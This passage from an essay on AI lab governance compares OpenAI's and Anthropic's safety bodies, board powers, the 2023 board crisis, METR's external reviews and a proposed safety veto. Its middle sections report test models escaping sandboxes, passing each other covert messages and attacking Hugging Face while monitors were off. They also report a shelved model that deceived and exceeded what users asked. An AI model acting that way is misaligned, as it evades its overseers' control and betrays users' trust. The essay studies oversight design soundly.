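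Auditors may also stop reporting serious faults because senior managers have won them over. The completion rate could then reach 100%, since the auditors would report only what managers were happy to fix. For this reason, Schuett recommends outside assurance to complement internal audit. A board could have an outside firm repeat a few randomly chosen audits each year without telling the internal auditors in advance. If the firm keeps finding serious faults that the internal auditors left out, the board should ask whether they lack skill, access or independence.

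## Boards, safety officers and the power to stop a release

An auditor whose findings managers ignore can take them to the board. Unlike a detector, the board can delay a release, replace the chief executive or pay for an expensive repair. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's new monitoring of its models adds about 20% in computing overhead. A safety researcher can show that such monitoring is necessary but can't commit the company to paying for it.

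The directors know much less than the safety officer because a test result usually reaches them only after a team leader has summarised it and an executive has passed it on. Suppose a company's tests reveal 80% of serious dangers, half of those findings reach the directors in a form they understand, and the directors act on 90% of the findings they receive. They would then stop 36% of dangerous releases. If they acted on every finding they received, they would stop only 40%. If they still acted on 90% but received 90% of the findings in a form they understood, they would stop about 65%.

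Employees can sometimes tell directors about bad news that a briefing left out. Anthropic gives its staff an emergency alert system, a forum for general concerns and an anonymous channel for reporting breaches of its safety policy. An OpenAI employee can ask for a summary of a model's test results. These arrangements make it more likely that somebody notices an omission, but they help the directors only if that person can reach them without going through an executive.

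### A group that advises executives

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of staff chosen by the company's leadership, assesses whether new models are too dangerous to release. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, last revised in April 2025, sets out the process. Staff test each frontier model for its ability to help with biological or chemical weapons, cyberattacks and the development of better AI. The group reads the results and determines whether the model has crossed the threshold for "High" or "Critical" capability. A model with High capability needs adequate safeguards before release, and one with Critical capability also needs them during development.

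The group then reads a report on the safeguards. It can recommend the release, ask for more tests or recommend stronger protections. OpenAI's chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision.

The group therefore has considerable power to establish the facts but none to decide the response. OpenAI blurs this division by asking the group to make its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk of severe harm. If an adviser softens her advice to avoid a delay, executives who then weigh the drawbacks of delay will count them twice. She could avoid this by reporting the risk separately from her view of how disruptive a safeguard would be.

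The framework is also voluntary. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by lawyers and advocates who track OpenAI's restructuring, points out that OpenAI wrote a narrower document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to comply with California's AI law and faces penalties only for violating that one. The narrower document leaves out the Safety Advisory Group's responsibilities. OpenAI promises in it to keep using the older framework, so the group still has its role, but if executives overruled the group, a California regulator might have no grounds to act.

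### An officer who shares the decision

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* committed the company to keeping a Responsible Scaling Officer. Under the version in force in 2025, test teams reported what a model could do and how well its safeguards worked, and the officer and the chief executive decided together whether the company could go ahead with a release. If both had to agree, the officer had a veto, at least on paper.

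The officer also interpreted the policy, oversaw the work done under it and received staff reports of breaches. An employee who thought the policy was failing would therefore have complained to the person who ran it. The first two officers, Sam McCandlish and Jared Kaplan, were co-founders of Anthropic. A co-founder can probably stand up to a chief executive better than an ordinary employee, but also owns shares whose value depends on successful releases.

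Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and now publishes Risk Reports, which assess the danger from its models and explain why it is continuing to develop and deploy them. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company can use a report to signal that the industry's overall risk is unacceptably high, even if it decides to proceed. The policy does not specify in advance how the company must respond to such a finding.

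The new policy requires approval from Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust when the decision to proceed rests partly on marginal risk, the danger a model adds to what other companies' models already pose. This is a good place for an extra check because every company can make the same argument. If five companies each have a model that is enough to help someone build a weapon, each can truthfully say that its own release adds no danger because the other four exist, even though together they created all of it. OpenAI's framework also lets the company relax its safeguards if a rival releases a comparable model without them. OpenAI must confirm that this has happened, acknowledge the change publicly and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's.

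The Trust's trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic. The Trust can elect some of the company's directors and, over time, a majority. Anthropic's board chose the first trustees, who choose their successors. The trustees receive the Risk Reports, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. They could have requested an outside review of the August 2026 report, but thezvi notes that they had not done so and wants them to request one next time.

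Electing directors is a slow way to influence a release. If executives plan to launch a model in two weeks, trustees who object can do little except try to persuade the current directors. Their power is more useful for deciding who will be on the board for later releases. Shareholders may have final authority, since Anthropic said in 2023 that a large enough supermajority of them could change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

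### A committee that can halt a release

OpenAI's board has a Safety and Security Committee that can intervene in individual decisions. The committee's chair is Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. When OpenAI reorganised the committee in 2024, The Decoder reported that senior managers would brief it on safety tests and that the committee and the full board could together delay a release.

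The committee gained firmer powers in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation controlled by its nonprofit. The attorneys general of Delaware and California had investigated the plan and demanded concessions. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists the terms. The committee belongs to the nonprofit and can require safety measures, including halting a release, even if the model is within the company's own risk thresholds. This lets it respond to a danger that nobody anticipated when writing the thresholds.

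To limit bias on safety and security issues, the terms also require the corporation's directors to consider only OpenAI's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits humanity, not shareholders' financial interests. The nonprofit appoints those directors and can remove them. Kolter may not sit on the corporation's board, but he can attend its meetings and must receive the same information as its directors.

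In *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*, a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report, Сизов (2026) describes the committee as having the final say on new models. That may be right, but Not For Private Gain notes that OpenAI has published neither the contract behind this power nor its definition of "safety and security". The definition matters because if an executive succeeds in classifying a dispute as commercial, the committee loses its authority over it and the corporation's directors can consider profits. In an interview carried by Fortune (2025), Kolter interpreted the committee's remit broadly, including chatbots that damage people's mental health.

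In that interview, he declined to say whether the committee had ever halted a release. In May 2026 he had to answer under oath as a witness in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman. Not For Private Gain quotes his testimony that the committee had formally requested two delays and had caused others by asking for more data before its final review. He said nobody had pushed back.

The informal delays show that a committee whose approval the company needs can slow a release just by asking questions. The lack of resistance could mean that executives respect the committee, or that it asked only for delays they were happy to accept. As with a reviewer's approval rate, judging from two delays whether the committee is careful requires some estimate of how many releases should have been delayed.

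The four arrangements differ in who does what:

| Arrangement | Who detects | Who decides | Who can overrule | Who appoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | OpenAI's testers and the group | Company leadership | The Safety and Security Committee | Company leadership |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, under the 2025 policy | Anthropic's testers | The officer and the chief executive | The board | Anthropic, from its own staff |
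| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | OpenAI's staff, mostly through managers' briefings | The committee, when it steps in | Presumably the full nonprofit board | The nonprofit board, which chooses its own members |
| Anthropic's board and Trust | Anthropic's staff and outside reviewers | Managers, with the approval of both bodies if they rely on marginal risk | The board directly, the Trust by electing directors | Shareholders and the Trust elect directors, and trustees choose new trustees |

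In every row, the company's own staff do most of the detecting, so even the committee with the strongest powers depends on people who work for the executives it oversees. The committee is also not fully independent of those executives. As of September 2026, Not For Private Gain could identify only one director of the nonprofit, Kolter, who did not also sit on the corporation's board. OpenAI had until late October to add a second.

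Paul Christiano's recent appointment should help the committee question what it hears. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) announced on September 9 that he was joining the nonprofit's board and the committee. He helped develop a standard method of training language models when he worked at OpenAI, so he can probably spot a weak test that a director from another field would miss. He also put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control over AI at 4% in the next year and 15% in the next three, and wrote that the industry was not on track to make that risk acceptable. He has committed himself to a view of the general danger but not to a finding about any particular model, though an executive might complain that he has made up his mind.

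### November 2023

OpenAI's board had tested its authority once before. On November 17, 2023, four of its six directors dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. Investors had no vote and nobody could formally overrule the board, but employees had much of the real authority because they could leave. Microsoft offered to hire Altman and his colleagues, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to go. Within five days OpenAI agreed to take Altman back, and three of the four directors left the board.

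One of the four, the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, had also assembled much of the case against Altman, so he both gathered evidence and helped decide what to do about it. He testified in 2025 that he had sent the outside directors a 52-page memo and that most of its screenshots came from another executive, Mira Murati. After the dismissal, OpenAI hired the law firm WilmerHale to review it. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the firm concluded that the board had acted without a full inquiry and without letting Altman respond.

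The firm also concluded that the directors had lost trust in Altman and had not acted out of concern about the safety of OpenAI's products. Helen Toner, another of the four, has said that he gave the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes, and that the directors learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter. The two accounts are compatible, because directors who can't believe what a chief executive tells them about safety can't oversee it, even when no particular product alarms them.

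The episode shows that staff and a business partner can undo a board's decision, but it is weaker evidence about stopping a release, because the board never tried to stop one. Losing a popular chief executive threatened the value of every employee's shares. Delaying one model by a month would have cost employees far less, so they would have had less reason to revolt.

In 2023 the directors also gave the staff almost no evidence, so employees had to decide whether to back a leader they knew without being able to check the accusation. A board that halts a release because of documented test results can show those results to employees.

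### What the committee may not have heard

On July 21, 2026, nine months after the committee gained its new powers, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped from their sandboxes and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Not For Private Gain compiled a timeline from OpenAI's disclosures and press reports. In May, a team at OpenAI noticed that agents from separate sandboxes were leaving each other messages, but did not understand what this meant. On June 27, responders linked suspicious activity to a cybersecurity test and advised that it did not need to be stopped. The agents crashed an internal server on July 4. OpenAI patched it and resumed cybersecurity testing three days later.

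About 700 agents took part in the attack. OpenAI took a week to realise that its own models were responsible, and did so only after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in. The monitors that read models' reasoning had not been running on these tests.

Several people at OpenAI had therefore seen part of the problem before the attack. It is not publicly known whether any of them, or their managers, told the Safety and Security Committee. If nobody did, OpenAI needs better rules on what staff must escalate, and giving the committee more powers would not help. If the committee knew and let the tests continue, the problem was its judgement. OpenAI has said the committee will oversee the investigation, which is awkward because the investigators may have to ask what the committee knew.

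The incident also shows a limit of any power over releases, because the models involved were still in testing. thezvi reports that Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report describes a model somewhat more capable than Claude Mythos 5 that the company will use only internally. If Anthropic's overseers examined models only before launch, they would never review it. OpenAI's committee can review development as well as deployment, but its members must know that a test is dangerous before they can ask for changes.

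### Who shelved GPT-6.1 Astra?

On September 1, 2026, OpenAI announced that its Astra model was its first to reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the model could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems, and ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released Astra within days, with stronger safeguards, but the outcome was different for its planned successor, GPT-6.1 Astra.

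The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026) reports that OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but its researchers raised concerns during internal testing. On September 28 the company confirmed that it would not release the model. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the press that the reasons were that the model showed high levels of deception and went beyond what users had asked without checking with them (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

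OpenAI's own researchers did the detecting in this case, but it is not clear who made the decision. Jain explained it to the public, but companies often send the relevant expert to explain a decision somebody else made. News reports attribute it to OpenAI as a whole. Under the Preparedness Framework, the leadership would normally have made the decision on the Safety Advisory Group's advice, though the Safety and Security Committee could also have required it. The two delays Kolter described in his testimony came before May, so neither was this one.

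The case proves different things depending on who made the decision. If executives accepted their researchers' advice, an advisory group was enough because everyone agreed. If the committee overruled executives who wanted to go ahead, the committee can use its power even when executives object. If Jain made the decision herself, OpenAI has given its safety chief a veto that its framework doesn't mention.

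The framework counts a model's good behaviour among the safeguards against severe harm. The Safety Advisory Group could therefore have found that a deceptive model lacked adequate safeguards, even though the framework doesn't treat deception as a dangerous capability in its own right. The committee would not have needed that reasoning, because it can halt even a model that passes every threshold.

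Even if executives decided freely, the decision was fairly easy because OpenAI's commercial interests and the public's safety both favoured waiting. A coding agent that lies about its work and exceeds its instructions is a bad product, and a second embarrassing incident after Hugging Face would have been expensive. A harder test would be a model that customers love and that mainly endangers other people. OpenAI could help outsiders judge such a case by publishing who made the decision and whether anyone with authority had argued for release.

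### METR, a detector without authority

METR, an independent evaluator, can't stop any company's release. Anthropic shows it confidential evidence, and METR publishes its opinion of Anthropic's conclusions. METR reviewed the part of the February 2026 Risk Report in which Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and the company's weaker models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automating research and development.

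METR agreed with this conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model, and METR thought the questions too coarse and the sample too small. Even if none of 20 randomly chosen employees thought that a model could do their jobs, the share of all staff who thought so could still be as high as 14%. METR found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". It also criticised the report for overlooking the possibility that AI could substantially speed up research well before it could do all of it.

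METR would probably have rejected the conclusion of Anthropic's report based on the report alone, but other evidence, including METR's own tests of the model, persuaded it. METR published its original review alongside a second version that allowed for changes it expected Anthropic to make to the report. A board should care about criticism of a report's argument even when the conclusion is right, because the company may use the same weak argument next time and be wrong.

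METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on November 5, 2026, drew on the company's internal data. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and thought that AI's help with the research probably explained most of the speed-up. In November METR also published its review of the August Risk Report, in which it found that Anthropic had understated the acceleration.

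Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers accelerate. Outsiders therefore have to take much of METR's reasoning on trust. The redactions would do less damage inside the company if Anthropic's directors and trustees, who have power over its executives, read the full version.

On November 10, Anthropic announced in an amended filing for its planned stock market listing that it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It wrote that it had based this judgment on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". The announcement came five days after METR's assessment, but the timing doesn't show that the assessment led to it. Anthropic had access to the same data and may have reached its view before METR published. Dated drafts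 of Anthropic's internal assessment could show whether its view changed after it saw METR's findings.

OpenAI has also begun to let outside detectors work inside the company. In November 2026 it announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire would evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. The arrangements include cooling-off periods, disclosure of conflicts of interest and a procedure for resolving disputes. That procedure would protect the assessors best if they could take disputes to the Safety and Security Committee, because otherwise the managers they criticise may decide the outcome.

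### Should safety staff have a veto?

If detectors depend on executives to listen, a company could give its head of safety the power to block a release. Whether this would improve decisions depends on what she and the executives each fail to take into account.

Suppose a needless delay costs the company and its users one unit, and releasing a dangerous model does 20 units of harm. By the cost rule, the company should delay whenever the chance of danger is above 4.8%. A chief executive who counts only a quarter of the harm, because most of it would fall on outsiders, delays only when the chance is above 16.7%. A head of safety who counts only half the cost of delay, because she never has to deal with the customers, delays whenever the chance is above 2.4%.

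The chief executive and the head of safety both make mistakes, but his are worse. If a model has a 10% chance of being dangerous, releasing it does 2 units of harm on average and delaying it does 0.9, so his decision to release it does 1.1 units more harm than a delay would. At 3%, her decision to delay does about 0.4 units more harm than a release would. But a more one-sided head of safety, who counts only a tenth of the harm from delay, could do much more damage. If 18 of 20 models have a 1% chance of being dangerous and two have a 10% chance, she blocks all 20, and delaying the 18 safer models does about 14 units more harm than releasing them would. The chief executive releases all 20, which does 2.2 units more harm than delaying the two riskier models would.

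Another argument for leaving the decision with executives is that they see more of the company. They may know that delaying a model would keep customers on an older one with weaker protections. They can also limit the first release to a few customers or pay for better monitoring, whereas a veto only lets a head of safety block the release.

The usual argument that executives should decide because they answer for the whole company is less convincing. A chief executive answers mainly to directors and shareholders. Shareholders profit from releases, and the people a model might harm have no vote. This is presumably why the attorneys general insisted that OpenAI's directors ignore shareholders' interests in safety decisions.

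A veto could also discourage engineers from showing safety staff a worrying result, much as the threat of suspension kept pilots from reporting their mistakes. This risk is smaller if the safety team runs its own tests on the finished model, because the team then depends less on what engineers choose to tell it.

The value of a veto also depends on who can dismiss the person holding it. A chief executive who can dismiss the head of safety may not need to overrule her, because he can replace her with someone who rarely objects. A company that wants its head of safety to use a veto therefore has to protect her from dismissal, as it would a chief auditor.

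With that protection, she may not need a permanent veto. The company could let her hold a release for up to 14 days while a board committee hears the chief executive's case and decides. Major models appear about every 110 days, so if she held one release in four for the full period, the average delay would be 3.5 days, or about 3% of the interval. The directors would also be better informed, because she would present her evidence to them directly and they would not have to rely on an executive's summary.

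The hold needs a default outcome in case the committee doesn't rule within 14 days. If the default were release, executives would have a reason to withhold documents until the deadline passed. Extending the hold is usually safer because the company can release a delayed model later but can't recall published weights. An exception makes sense when the new model fixes a flaw that attackers are already exploiting.

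A committee of part-time directors would struggle to check both sides' technical claims in two weeks without help. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that OpenAI's nonprofit employed anyone to help the committee oversee the company.
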